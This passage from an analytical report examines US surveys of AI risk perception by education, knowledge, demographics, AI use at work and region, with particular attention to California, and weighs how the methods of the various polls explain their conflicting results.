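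Non-graduates may be more willing to accept a ban because they have less trust in regulators to manage the risk, rather than necessarily because they are more afraid. They were less keen than graduates on nearly every form of official oversight on the AI Policy Institute's list, such as shared international safety standards (49% compared with 64%) and compulsory safety tests before release (66% compared with 80%). The two groups gave nearly the same answer on whether to allow data centres in their own community with no rules on AI.

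Non-graduates were also less willing to give an opinion, answering "not sure" more often than graduates on every AI question in the AI Policy Institute's poll. If a survey reports only the share of people who are worried, a group that answers "not sure" more often will seem less worried than it is.

### Knowing about AI

Education is a poor stand-in for knowledge of AI, because a history degree, for example, doesn't teach how a language model works. When pollsters ask people directly how much they know about AI, those who claim to know more tend to be more worried, which is the opposite of what the crude deficit model predicts. In the late 2024 YouGov survey, 36% of all adults were concerned about extinction, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. Quinnipiac's March poll found the same pattern for concern about AI in general. Half of the people who said they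 knew a great deal were very concerned. The share was 39% among those who said they knew a good amount, 35% among those who said just some and 31% among those who said hardly anything.

The trend is less consistent when the "somewhat concerned" are included, with totals of 79%, 83%, 83% and 70% from most to least knowledge. People who feel they know a great deal are more often alarmed than those in the middle, but also slightly more often relaxed.

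There are two reasons to be careful with these results. People who say they know a lot about AI may not, and worry can also lead people to learn about it. Someone frightened by a news story about AI may read many more and then report knowing a great deal.

The Future of Life Institute tried to get round the first problem by testing people's knowledge of AI. High scorers were more likely than others to see the risks of very advanced AI as a good reason not to develop it. But the test included questions on whether AI can deceive humans and whether it can act to prevent its own shutdown. A person who already thought AI was dangerous would tend to guess "yes" to both and so score high without knowing anything about it. A quiz on how AI models learn would be a fairer test of whether knowing more about AI makes people worry more.

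### Holding other traits constant

All the comparisons so far are crosstabs, and graduates differ from other Americans in many ways. They earn more, for instance. In the YouGov poll, 49% of people with family incomes below $50,000 were concerned about extinction, compared with 43% of those above $100,000. This difference is as small as the one between the education groups and could explain it. Adjusting for income would not isolate the effect of a degree, because a higher income is partly a result of having one.

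In regressions from earlier surveys, education was at most a minor predictor of views about AI. In the 2023 supplement to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, run by the Sentience Institute, an American research group, the most consistent predictors were age, sex, politics, religion and exposure to stories about AI. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, the 2025 study with the eight-item scale of concerns, linked concern to experience with chatbots, trust in science, attitudes to innovation and gender. That scale combines present-day harms, so it provides little evidence about fear of catastrophe.

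In 2026 crosstabs from the AI Policy Institute's poll, 44% of women and 23% of men were "mostly concerned" about AI. That 21-point gap was larger than the 6-point gap between non-graduates and graduates. On extinction, however, YouGov found almost no difference between men (45%) and women (46%). Sex seems to matter for unease about AI as a whole and much less for fear of extinction.

The 2023 findings on age and politics may already be out of date. The AI Policy Institute found that 49% of voters aged 65 and over were mostly concerned about AI, compared with 27% of those under 35. The Wisconsin survey found the reverse, with 57% of people aged 18 to 25 rating AI very or extremely risky for society, compared with 44% of those 65 and over. Sampling may explain some of the difference, because the first poll covered likely voters and the second all adults, and young voters are not typical of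 young people. But Pew's series also shows the earlier age gap closing, so a regression fitted to 2023 data could easily get the sign of the age effect wrong today.

Political differences have changed more. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Party differences appear in broader questions too. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious.

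Not every survey finds this split. In October 2025, Eom and colleagues found that 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans thought AI very or extremely risky for society, and they describe AI as a relatively nonpartisan issue. The split may be very recent, or it may depend on the question asked. Cultural cognition theory predicts that, if it lasts, it will be widest among graduates. The flat education figures above could hide this pattern, and the published crosstabs can't rule it out because they show education and party separately. A regression could rule it out if it allowed the effect of education to differ by party.

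### Whether the two worries compete

In YouGov's April poll, 45% of people were concerned about extinction and 81% about deepfakes. Those shares add up to 126%, so at least 26% of people must have been concerned about both. That is at least 58% of those concerned about extinction, and the true overlap is probably larger. Some critics fear that talk of extinction draws concern away from the harms AI does now, but this overlap limits how far that can be true. If it happened on a large scale, people worried about extinction would tend not to worry about deepfakes or jobs.

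Democrats were the most concerned about both extinction (52%) and the replacement of human jobs (81%), followed by Republicans (48% and 79%) and independents (38% and 70%). Both worries have grown. Concern about extinction rose by 9 points in YouGov's surveys between late 2024 and April 2026. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% in Quinnipiac's surveys between April 2025 and March 2026.

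These group averages and trends don't prove that the same people worry about both catastrophe and present-day harms, because averages for the two worries can move together even when different people hold them. In the 2025 study with the eight-item scale, people who worried about one item did tend to worry about the others, but no item concerned extinction. Some of that link may also come from respondents who habitually choose "very concerned" whatever the question. Experiments, not polls, are needed to test whether reading about catastrophe makes people care less about present-day harms.

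Pollsters can also ask people to choose between fears that they might not see as competing. Quinnipiac asked adults in September whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. More chose humans (52%) than AI agents (33%). But 73% of the same sample were concerned about human survival, so at least 25% of adults, or about a third of those concerned about survival, must also have chosen humans.

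## Surveys of workers: does using AI calm fear or feed it?

A degree is a poor guide to how much contact a person has with AI. Researchers can measure that contact more directly by asking workers whether they use AI, how often and for what. Two American surveys did this and got opposite results. AI users were more afraid for their jobs than non-users in one survey and much less afraid in the other. Both surveys measured fear of job loss, a present-day harm, and neither asked about catastrophic risk.

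### Two surveys that disagree

For *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed 25,146 people in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. They asked respondents how likely they were, from 0 to 100%, to lose their job to generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video) within two years. Workers who used generative AI on the job gave an average of 25%, and other workers gave 18%.

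These are average probabilities, so the first figure doesn't mean that a quarter of users expect to lose their jobs. Only 10% of users put the chance above half. More non-users than users (53% compared with 40%) put it below 5%. If all of those people answered 2%, the remaining users must have averaged about 40% and the remaining non-users about 36%. On that assumption, the groups differ mainly in how many people feel safe, and much less in how frightened the others are.

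The 7-point gap may compare answers from different dates. Before March 2026, Hartley and colleagues asked the question only of people who used AI at work, so all the non-users' answers come from the final wave. If the users' average includes earlier waves and fear was growing, the gap on any one date was probably larger than 7 points. The non-user group also leaves out anyone who had never heard of generative AI.

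The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American think tank, found the opposite in a survey of over 1,500 workers. EIG's *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion* reports that workers who didn't use AI were 31 points more likely than users to call it a threat to the availability or quality of jobs, and 18 points more likely to call it a threat to their own career. Overall, 42% of workers saw a threat to jobs and 24% to their own career. If the 18-point gap isn't adjusted for other differences between the groups, about 36% of non-users and 18% of users felt their own career was threatened.

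Both teams think people learn from using AI, but they disagree about what people learn. EIG suggests that users become calmer because they see the technology's current limitations or notice how it can complement their work. Hartley and colleagues think users discover how much of their job AI can do.

### Learning by doing

Hartley and colleagues call their explanation learning by doing. Workers try AI on real tasks and see which ones it can do. Those who find that it only helps with drafting conclude that it makes them faster, while those who find that it does the work they were hired for conclude that an employer might not need them. Workers can reach the second conclusion before anyone loses a job. That would explain why fear is high even though Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of AI on layoffs or, in their main analysis, on job postings.

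Hartley and colleagues also compared workers by their occupation's AI exposure score, using the scores based on the 2023 ratings and splitting occupations at the median. Workers in the more exposed occupations put their chance of losing their job to AI at 21%, compared with 16% for workers in the less exposed ones. Selection into use is less of a problem here because a worker who avoids AI out of fear still has the same exposure score.

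However, exposed workers might be more fearful for reasons other than using AI, such as having read that their jobs are at risk. Exposure scores predict use fairly well. Across broad occupational groups, Hartley and colleagues' fitted line predicts that 52% of workers would use AI in a group with a score of 0.65 (0.16 + 0.55 × 0.65), although office workers use it less than the line predicts. But even if use were 30 points higher in the more exposed half, the 7-point gap in fear between users and non-users would account for only about 2 points (0.3 × 7) of the 5-point difference in fear between the halves.

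Hartley and colleagues found that, among people who used AI at work, each extra ten hours of use a week went with a 3.2-point higher estimate of the chance of losing their job (95% range roughly 2.5 to 3.9). They held broad occupational group, gender, race, age and education constant. The median user spent five hours a week with AI, which at this rate adds only 1.6 points, so hours alone can't explain most of the gap between users and non-users.

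The link with hours could also run the other way. Someone who fears replacement may use AI more to keep up, and a company that plans to cut staff may push its employees to use it. Hartley and colleagues raise the second possibility when they study layoffs, so they avoid comparing layoffs directly with actual AI use. The same problem applies to their evidence on fear.

They also divided AI users at the median level of fear and compared what the two halves used AI for. The table gives the percentage of each half who chose each task.

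| Task | More fearful users | Less fearful users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technology design | 18.9 | 12.9 |
| Speaking | 13.4 | 8.7 |
| Equipment maintenance | 9.6 | 5.2 |
| Mathematics | 14.3 | 10.1 |
| Programming | 16.9 | 12.8 |
| Critical thinking | 22.6 | 23.9 |
| Learning strategies | 17.3 | 21.3 |
| Writing | 33.9 | 48.5 |

Hartley and colleagues infer that people worry more when AI does a core part of their job, but they didn't ask which tasks were core. Writing is a core task for many lawyers. Lawyers and judicial clerks were among the heaviest users of AI for writing, yet those who used AI put their chance of losing their job to it at only 11%. Software developers who used AI put theirs at 26%, barely above the 25% average for all users, even though programming is their core task. The table is good evidence that fearful and calm users do different things with AI, but weaker evidence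 that people worry more because AI does a core part of their job.

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) adds some support from outside the United States, based on answers from 80,508 Claude users around the world. The company compared people's worries with observed exposure, the share of a job's tasks for which people use Claude. For every 10-point rise in exposure, the share of respondents who said AI was replacing their role, or soon would, rose by 1.3 points. People in the most exposed quarter mentioned this worry three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter.

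The respondents who said AI had sped up their work most were more worried than those who reported smaller gains, but people whom AI had slowed down were also worried. Some of them were artists and writers who found it too rigid to help them but still feared that it would make work harder to find. Learning by doing can't explain their fear, because the tool had worked poorly for them. They may have been thinking of clients who would accept worse work at a lower price.

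Anthropic's respondents were all users with personal accounts who chose to take part, so the survey can't show how they differ from non-users. Nobody asked them directly whether they feared for their jobs. Claude inferred both occupation and worry from open-ended answers, which makes the size of these effects uncertain.

### What EIG's percentages mean

EIG also modeled workers' concern about AI. Of the differences in concern about jobs in general that the model explained, a group of pessimistic beliefs accounted for 47%, AI use for about 37%, and personal characteristics such as age, income and education for about 16%. The figures for concern about workers' own careers were similar. A model like this could easily leave most of the differences between workers unexplained.

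EIG used a Shapley decomposition, which divides credit among overlapping explanations. Suppose AI use alone explains 9% of the variation in concern, beliefs alone explain 11%, and the two together explain 15%. Use adds 9 points if a researcher enters it first, but only 4 (15 − 11) if beliefs go first. A Shapley decomposition averages over the possible orders, so use gets 6.5 points and beliefs get 8.5. Use then accounts for 43% of what the model explains (6.5/15) but only 6.5% of the variation in concern.

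EIG's published gaps give a rough idea of the real scale. For two yes-or-no measures, the share of variation that one explains in the other is

gap² × p(1−p) / q(1−q)

where p is the share of workers who don't use AI and q is the share who call it a threat. With a 31-point gap, p = 0.33 and q = 0.42, the result is about 9% for jobs in general. With an 18-point gap and q = 0.24, it is about 4% for people's own careers. AI use is the best single predictor in EIG's survey, yet knowing whether someone uses AI tells us little about how worried that particular person is.

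The role of beliefs is hard to interpret because some of them are close to the fear they are supposed to explain. For example, people who believe good jobs are hard to find in America are already pessimistic about the labour market, and may believe this partly because of AI. Finding that they also see AI as a threat to jobs doesn't reveal much about where the fear comes from.

### Whether both surveys can be right

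EIG counted personal use of AI, but Hartley and colleagues did not. In EIG's survey, 36% of workers used AI for work, 50% used it for personal tasks and 64% did at least one of these, so 28% used it only for personal tasks. Hartley and colleagues would class that 28% as non-users.

This could reverse the result only if people who use AI just at home were unusually calm. If an estimated 36% of non-users and 18% of users felt threatened in their careers, workplace users would be as likely to feel threatened as everyone else only if about 10% of the home-only group did. The figure would have to be even lower for workplace users to be the more fearful group, as Hartley and colleagues found.

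Anthropic (2026) reports a separate survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. People who used AI at work every day were less likely to be worried about job loss than those who didn't use AI at all (54% compared with 70%). Worry fell steadily as use increased, so how often people use AI doesn't explain why the two studies disagree either. However, the sample included people without jobs, who may have been thinking of other people's livelihoods.

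Selection explains EIG's result more easily. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) reports from a Gallup study that AI users are more likely to hold good jobs already. In EIG's survey, 72% of workers earning over $50,000 used AI, compared with 49% of workers in rural areas. Anthropic found that nearly two-thirds of people who used AI daily both at work and at home were early adopters of technology, compared with 30% of the public. Such people might have worried less about AI even if they had never used it.

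Non-users may also have less secure jobs for reasons unrelated to AI. *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off* (Revell, 2026) reports that 62% of laid-off workers in Gallup data did not use AI, but only 1% of those laid off gave AI or automation as the reason. By comparison, 54% of employees in the study that Jones describes had not used AI at work (Chalfant, 2026, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*). The difference is modest, and the figures come from separate analyses.

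This kind of selection makes Hartley and colleagues' result more striking, because their users were also better paid and better educated, yet felt less safe. A second kind of selection could help explain it. AI is most useful in the jobs it threatens, so people who use it at work tend to hold those jobs. Neither survey can separate an effect of use from these two kinds of selection; that would take an experiment.

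The most important difference between the two surveys is probably the type of question they asked. Hartley and colleagues asked only about the chance of a loss. EIG asked whether AI was a threat, an opportunity or neutral, so its respondents had to weigh losses against gains. A designer who sees a 25% chance of losing her job to AI and a 75% chance of earning more with its help would probably call it an opportunity. A warehouse worker who sees a 10% chance of losing his job and no chance of gaining would call it a threat. The designer would therefore give a higher probability of loss than the warehouse worker in the Hartley survey and a more positive answer in EIG's, without contradicting herself.

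The table sorts the main results by the type of question.

| Study | Question | More worried group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hartley and colleagues | Chance of losing own job to AI | Workplace users; exposed occupations |
| Anthropic, Claude users | Own role already going, or soon to go (inferred from answers) | Exposed occupations |
| EIG | Threat, opportunity or neutral | Non-users |
| Pew Research Center, 2023 | Will AI help or hurt you more? | Less exposed industries |
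| Anthropic, US public | Worried about job loss? | Non-users |

People close to AI express more fear than others when asked how likely a loss is, and less when asked about AI's overall effect. In line with this, Pew's 2023 survey found that 32% of workers in the information and technology sector expected AI to help them more than hurt them over the next 20 years, while 11% expected the reverse. Among all workers, the figures were 19% and 17%.

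Anthropic's survey of the public is harder to explain this way, because it asked about worry without asking people to weigh gains against losses. But worry depends on how bad a loss would be, as well as how likely it is. An engineer with savings and other job offers can think a layoff is quite likely without worrying much about it. A survey could test this explanation by asking the same workers for a probability, an overall judgement and a level of worry.

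### Who expects to gain

If people close to AI see both more to gain and more to lose, expected gains should rise with education and pay. A June 2026 poll supports this. Ipsos surveyed 1,533 members of the American workforce for Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive economic policy group. *AI at Work* (2026) reports that 46% of graduates thought AI would help them with their work and improve their job, compared with 19% of people with a high school education. Four in ten workers earning over $100,000 expected the same.

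AI use differs along similar lines. About 80% of graduates used it at work at least occasionally, while half of workers without a degree who earned under $50,000 never did. Among white-collar workers, 54% used it at least monthly, compared with 21% of blue-collar workers. Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* (2026) gives a margin of error of 2.7 points for the whole sample, and these gaps are much too large to be due to chance.

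Low-paid workers were also more likely to think that AI would replace their own job outright (10% versus 5%). Hartley and colleagues found greater fear in occupations more exposed to AI, where pay is usually higher, but the two findings may not conflict. Groundwork Collaborative's respondents chose between possible effects on their job. A well-paid analyst who saw a 25% chance of replacement and a larger chance of improvement would choose improvement, and the results would not show the risk of replacement.

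When asked about workers in general, two-thirds of respondents expected AI to make work worse by eliminating jobs and increasing pressure on staff. Ipsos found that this view was about equally common across education, income, race and gender. Many graduates therefore expect AI to improve their own job but make work worse for most people. The sociotropic account predicts this kind of agreement between groups about other people's jobs. Among the workers surveyed, 51% expected the benefits of AI to go mostly or entirely to owners and executives, and 6% expected them to go mostly or entirely to workers.

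### Fear of obsolescence since 2017

Gallup has the longest series on whether workers fear for their own jobs. It asks whether they worry that technology, including robots and other software as well as AI, will make their job obsolete. Astro Awani's *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026), a Malaysian news report on the poll, puts the share who worried at 13% in 2017. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete* put it at 22% in 2023. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that it was 27% in August 2026, up seven points in a year.

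The one-year rise could be due to chance. Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults, of whom only 507 had jobs. The margin of error on the change is about 7 points, allowing for weighting and assuming a similar sample the year before. The doubling since 2017 is far too large to be due to chance.

Almost all the recent growth in worry that technology could make one's job obsolete has been among graduates. The Hill's *More Americans worry technology could make their jobs obsolete* reports that 8% of graduates worried in 2021 and 20% in 2023. By August 2026, 29% did. Among non-graduates it was 24% in 2023, little changed from 2021, and 25% in 2026. Graduates used to feel much safer than other workers and no longer do. The change began around the release of ChatGPT, which suggests that graduates were reacting to a technology that could do office work, whether or not they used it themselves.

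Age complicates comparisons between users and non-users. Astro Awani reports that over a third of workers aged 18 to 44 worried about obsolescence, compared with about a fifth of those aged 45 and over. Younger workers also use AI more, so users would look more fearful in an unadjusted comparison even if using AI had no effect. Hartley and colleagues adjusted for age when they studied hours of use, but the 25% and 18% averages don't hold age constant.

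As with extinction, fewer people expect job loss than worry about it. In another Gallup survey, from February 2026, 18% of workers thought it likely that technology would eliminate their job within five years, up from 15% in 2025, according to LatestLY's *AI adoption in American workplaces increases amid growing concerns over job displacement*.

The link between education and fear for jobs also changes with the question. In Anthropic's survey of the public, people with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 points more likely to be worried about job loss than people with a high school education or less. But in The Center Square's June 2026 *Poll*, voters with less education were more concerned about AI taking their jobs, and about 40% of those with a high school education or less were very concerned. Anthropic counted anyone who was at least somewhat worried, and kept people who answered "don't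 know" in the total. If less educated people gave that answer more often, as they did in the polls on extinction, some of the gap in Anthropic's survey would reflect their reluctance to give an opinion.

### Almost no evidence about catastrophe

None of the surveys by Hartley and colleagues, EIG, Ipsos or Gallup asked workers about extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Anthropic's survey of the public comes closest, with a list of 20 possible harms that included AI "going rogue". Between a quarter and a half of Americans were worried about this. At least a quarter had some worry about each harm, but only job loss, dependence on AI for thinking, and misinformation worried a majority.

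The 6% of Americans who used AI every day both at work and at home were less worried than the public about each of the 20 harms, including rogue AI. Anthropic thinks this probably reflects the outlook of early adopters. The public also includes retired people and others without jobs, so the comparison doesn't isolate workplace use. The phrase "going rogue" is also as ambiguous as "loss of control".

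Fear for jobs and fear of catastrophe may not rise together, so researchers can't infer one from the other. Watching AI write a working program may lead someone to take warnings about more powerful systems seriously, while a worker who spends the day correcting its mistakes may find those warnings absurd and still expect an employer to replace staff with it. Hartley and colleagues already record hours, tasks and occupation, so adding a question about extinction to their survey would show whether heavier users worry more about that too.

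## Regional surveys: tech hubs, rural areas and data centre neighbours

Closeness to AI is harder to measure by place than by work, where a survey can ask people whether they use it. Polls that compare regions can show where people worry more, but they can't easily separate the effect of living in a place from differences in who chooses to live there. The most detailed evidence comes from California, which has both leading AI companies and large areas far from them.

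### The San Francisco Bay Area

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, surveyed 1,601 Californian adults in June and July 2025. *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025) compares the Bay Area with Los Angeles, the Central Valley, the Inland Empire (Riverside and San Bernardino counties), and Orange and San Diego counties. About 90% of Californians live in these regions. Too few respondents lived elsewhere to report separately, so the comparison leaves out some of the most rural Californians.

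Most of the published comparisons set the Bay Area against the whole state. This understates the contrast, because the statewide figure includes the Bay Area. If a fifth of respondents lived there, the figure for everyone else is

(statewide figure − 0.2 × Bay Area figure) / 0.8

55% of Bay Area workers used AI at work daily or occasionally, compared with 44% of all Californian workers. If Bay Area workers make up 20% of the state's total, the figure for the rest of the state is (44 − 0.2 × 55)/0.8, or about 41%.

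The one-fifth share is an assumption, because Klaus and colleagues don't report how many respondents lived in each region. But it fits their results on teaching about AI in schools, which 56% supported in the Bay Area and 43% in the other regions. If a fifth of the sample lived in the Bay Area, statewide support would be 0.2 × 56 + 0.8 × 43 = 45.6%, which rounds to the reported 46%.

The table uses this assumption. For the questions put only to workers, it also assumes that 60% of respondents had jobs.

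| Percentage who | Bay Area | Whole state | Rest of state | Gap | Margin of error on gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use AI at work (workers) | 55 | 44 | 41 | 14 | 11 |
| Expect to use it more at work (workers) | 61 | 48 | 45 | 16 | 11 |
| Support teaching about AI in schools | 56 | 46 | 43 | 13 | 8.5 |
| Call AI very important to the US economy | 35 | 27 | 25 | 10 | 8 |
| Are comfortable with companies using their personal data | 33 | 25 | 23 | 10 | 8 |

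The margin of error for the whole sample is 3.4 points. For a fifth of the sample it is √5 times as wide, or 7.6 points, and for the other four-fifths it is 3.8 points. The margin on the gap between the two groups is √(7.6² + 3.8²), or 8.5 points when opinion is evenly split. The 13-point gap on schools is larger than that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

The difference on the economy is probably real, but this result is less certain. The Bay Area differs from the state by 8 points, which is about as large as the Bay Area's own margin of error. Taking the Bay Area out of the statewide figure raises the gap to about 10 points, just above the gap's margin of error of 8. If the Bay Area sample was smaller than assumed, the gap could fall within that margin. Klaus and colleagues also compared many groups on many questions, and about one comparison in twenty will exceed its margin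 by chance even if the groups don't differ.

The regional gap may exist because the Bay Area has many graduates and high earners, even if living near AI companies has no effect. Among all Californians, 35% of graduates and 35% of people with incomes above $100,000 called AI very important to the national economy, the same share as in the Bay Area. High earners were also as likely as Bay Area workers to use AI at work (55%). A regression could test this explanation, but the published results are crosstabs.

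### Less gloom about jobs, more worry about errors

Klaus and Baldassare (2025) found in *The Bay Area Stands Alone on AI* that Bay Area residents are less likely than other Californians to think that AI will lead to fewer jobs. In every region, though, including the Bay Area, people were most often pessimistic about AI's long-run effect on their own job opportunities. About half of the state's workers expected AI to leave them with fewer opportunities, and 8% expected more.

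Los Angeles residents were the most pessimistic on this question, with 57% expecting fewer opportunities. AI threatens film and television work there, and it was one of the issues in the Hollywood writers' and actors' strikes of 2023. On most questions about work, Klaus and Baldassare found that Los Angeles residents answered more like people in the Central Valley, a largely agricultural region, than like people in the Bay Area. Los Angeles is the biggest city in the state, so city life can't explain the Bay Area's different answers.

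A simpler explanation is that AI creates work in the Bay Area and threatens existing work in Los Angeles. The risk-insurance account predicts this pattern. Selection could also produce it, because people who like technology move to the Bay Area and people who want to write films move to Los Angeles.

Using AI at work might explain part of the Bay Area's optimism. DHM Research's *Californians Are Using AI at Work* (2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 500 Californian adults. Among workers who used AI, 62% said AI in the workplace was good for workers, compared with 27% of those who didn't use it. If workplace use is 14 points higher in the Bay Area than elsewhere, as estimated above, this 35-point difference would make Bay Area workers about 5 points more positive (0.14 × 35). But 45% of the users also thought AI could replace their own job, compared with 37% of all workers. The national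 surveys of workers also found that the people closest to the technology liked it more and saw more risk to themselves.

Klaus and Baldassare also found that Bay Area residents worried more than other Californians about four present-day harms: bias, harmful content, lower-quality work and hallucinations (false statements an AI model makes up). Levels of concern about privacy, deepfakes, fraud and misinformation were largely similar across regions.

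Klaus and Baldassare think that using AI has made Bay Area residents more aware of its risks. This is plausible for hallucinations and poor work, which people are most likely to notice when they rely on AI. People can receive scam calls or see deepfakes without using AI, which might explain why the regions agree about those risks. Party may also explain some of the worry about bias. In Carnegie's survey, 89% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans were concerned that AI systems might treat disadvantaged people unfairly, and the Bay Area is heavily Democratic. If the region had 20 points more Democrats and 20 points fewer Republicans than the rest of the state, party alone would raise its concern about bias by about 5 points.

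Klaus and Baldassare don't give the size of these gaps. Statewide, 53% worried about harmful content, 48% about bias and 47% about hallucinations. A Bay Area figure would have to be about 7 points above the statewide one for the difference to be clearly more than chance, so at least 54% for hallucinations.

If the result holds up, it counts against the idea that people in a tech hub worry less about present-day harms in general. The psychometric paradigm predicts that they would worry less because they benefit from the industry, but many residents don't seem to feel that they benefit. Joint Venture Silicon Valley, a local think tank, polled about 1,800 residents for its *2026 Silicon Valley Poll*. More than three in four said that leading technology companies had too much power, and almost four in five said that only the wealthy could thrive there. Almost half struggled to cover their monthly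 expenses. Russell Hancock, who runs the think tank, told the San Jose Mercury News that "tech is split", with half deeply fearful. He was talking about AI worries in general, so he could have meant lost jobs, catastrophe or both.

### Catastrophic risk in the Californian surveys

Carnegie gave survey respondents a list of AI risks and asked which ones worried them. Statewide, privacy was the most common choice, at 72%, while 56% chose loss of human control and 38% chose the use of AI to help build or acquire chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

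Loss of control ranked above job loss (49%). This seems to conflict with the usual finding that people worry more about present-day harms, but some people who chose "loss of control" may not have had a catastrophe in mind. The weapons item, which describes a catastrophe more clearly, ranked above only climate damage and energy costs (35% each). TechEquity's *How Californians Feel About AI* (2025), a separate survey that spring, found much the same, with 64% concerned about deepfakes and 34% about AI taking control of nuclear weapons.

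Klaus and colleagues report only statewide figures for loss of control and weapons. Klaus and Baldassare say the Bay Area stands out on four risks and the regions agree on four others, but neither group includes these two risks. TechEquity's figure for nuclear weapons is also statewide. The published results of these surveys therefore don't show whether Bay Area residents fear an AI catastrophe more or less than other Californians.

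### Outlook, sex and place

TechEquity, which argues for stronger AI rules, commissioned a survey of 1,400 Californian adults in April and May 2025. Of these adults, 55% were more concerned than excited about AI's future and 33% were more excited than concerned. Adults in the Inland Empire and Sacramento were among the most concerned. Orange County was the only region where excitement was more common than concern.

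TechEquity concludes that sex divides Californians more than any other trait. Its analysts used a procedure called CHAID, which splits a sample by whichever trait separates people's answers most clearly, then splits each resulting group the same way. TechEquity gives age, sex, education and use of technology as examples of these traits. It doesn't mention place, so the procedure may not have compared sex with place.

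The difference between the sexes is large. *California AI Compass*, a fuller account by Diffusion.Au, which ran the survey, reports that among registered voters under 50, men were a net 44 points more positive about AI than women. A net score is the share who are excited minus the share who are concerned, so it exaggerates differences. If 60% of men and 38% of women were excited and the rest were concerned, their net scores would be +20 and −24, a difference of 44 points, but the shares who were excited would differ by only 22 points.

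Sex seems to matter at least as much as place for general attitudes to AI. In Carnegie's survey, support for teaching about AI in schools was 15 points higher among men than women (53% compared with 38%), and 13 points higher in the Bay Area than in the other regions. Men and women differed by 16 points on whether AI could help people become better-informed voters, while the Bay Area and the Central Valley differed by 9. The same may not be true of fears about catastrophe, since YouGov found almost no difference between men and women nationally in fear of extinction.

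Diffusion.Au argues that outlook matters more than either. It used cluster analysis, a method that groups people who give similar answers, to sort Californians into five types:

- Market Optimists (14%) are excited about AI and wary of government.
- Hopeful Regulators (23%) are excited too but want strong rules.
- Pragmatic Skeptics (14%) worry about jobs, inequality and privacy but are open to practical solutions.
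- Alarmed Populists (19%) are almost all worried, and often describe AI in terms borrowed from science fiction.
- The Cautiously Disengaged (30%) are mostly concerned but don't see AI as relevant to their lives.

Stone (2025), in *Mapping California's AI Tribes, From Optimists to Alarmed Populists*, says that outlooks like these predict political behaviour far better than age, income or geography. The survey is weak evidence for this, because Diffusion.Au used people's attitudes to AI to define the groups. For example, 96% of Alarmed Populists and 18% of Market Optimists were more concerned than excited. That difference is bigger than any between regions, but groups defined by their attitudes to AI would naturally differ in those attitudes. A fairer test would define the groups by general values, such as trust in business and government, and measure how well those values predict worry about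 AI.

The groups are still useful for comparing places. Alarmed Populists are the closest of the five to people who fear catastrophe, and one of them called AI "capable of ending our civilization as we know it". Diffusion.Au says they are concentrated in Los Angeles County and the Bay Area, but this is only because so many Californians live there. The share of a region's respondents who are Alarmed Populists equals the group's share of the state (19%) multiplied by the region's share of all Alarmed Populists, divided by the region's share of the sample.

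| Region | Share of sample | Share of all Alarmed Populists | Alarmed Populists within the region |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Los Angeles County | 26% | 25% | 18% |
| Bay Area | 20% | 20% | 19% |
| Inland Empire | 11% | 13% | 22% |
| Fresno | 7% | 10% | 27% |

Alarmed Populists are exactly as common in the Bay Area as in the state as a whole. The Fresno figure is 8 points higher than the state's, which Diffusion.Au takes as a sign that people further from the technology industry are more anxious. But the difference could easily be chance, because Fresno makes up only 7% of the sample, or about 100 people, which gives a margin of error of about 9 points before adjusting for weighting.

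Diffusion.Au also describes the Bay Area as unusually sceptical of the industry, but some of its own figures suggest otherwise. Among the region's registered voters, 41% viewed Silicon Valley executives favourably and 35% unfavourably, a net score of +6, compared with −10 statewide. Bay Area residents seem less hostile to these executives than other Californians, even if many of them think technology companies have too much power.

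Living in the Bay Area doesn't seem to make people much more likely to try AI, either. In Diffusion.Au's data, 67% of Bay Area voters had used a popular chatbot, compared with 66% of Californian adults. In Carnegie's survey, the gap was larger for regular use at work. An engineer in San Francisco is much more likely than a bartender there to depend on a chatbot, though both may have tried one.

Technology workers were most common among the Market Optimists and the Hopeful Regulators, two of the survey's five types. People in the industry therefore tended to be excited about AI but disagreed about whether government should regulate it. TechEquity also lists "tech-savvy" adults among the groups more excited than concerned, but that result doesn't show how technology workers feel. The survey uses the term for registered voters who follow the news, take part in politics, and regularly post their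 opinions on social media, and someone can do all of that without knowing anything about AI.

### City and countryside

Comparing rural and urban Americans in a national poll is difficult because a typical sample contains few rural people. If a fifth of the respondents in a poll with an overall margin of error of 3.5 points live in rural areas, the margin on the gap between them and everyone else is about 9 points. The poll could therefore miss a real difference of 5 or 6 points.

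A survey by the Economic Innovation Group found that rural workers were more likely than other workers to see AI as a threat to jobs. But a survey by the job site Indeed found that rural workers were less afraid of losing their own job, with 26% worried compared with 36% of city workers.

Both results can be true because the surveys asked different questions. Indeed asked about job loss from any cause, so a city worker worried about a merger or a recession would count as afraid even if they had never thought about AI. Indeed also asked respondents about their own jobs, while the Economic Innovation Group asked about jobs in general, so rural workers' greater concern may be for the wider workforce rather than for themselves.

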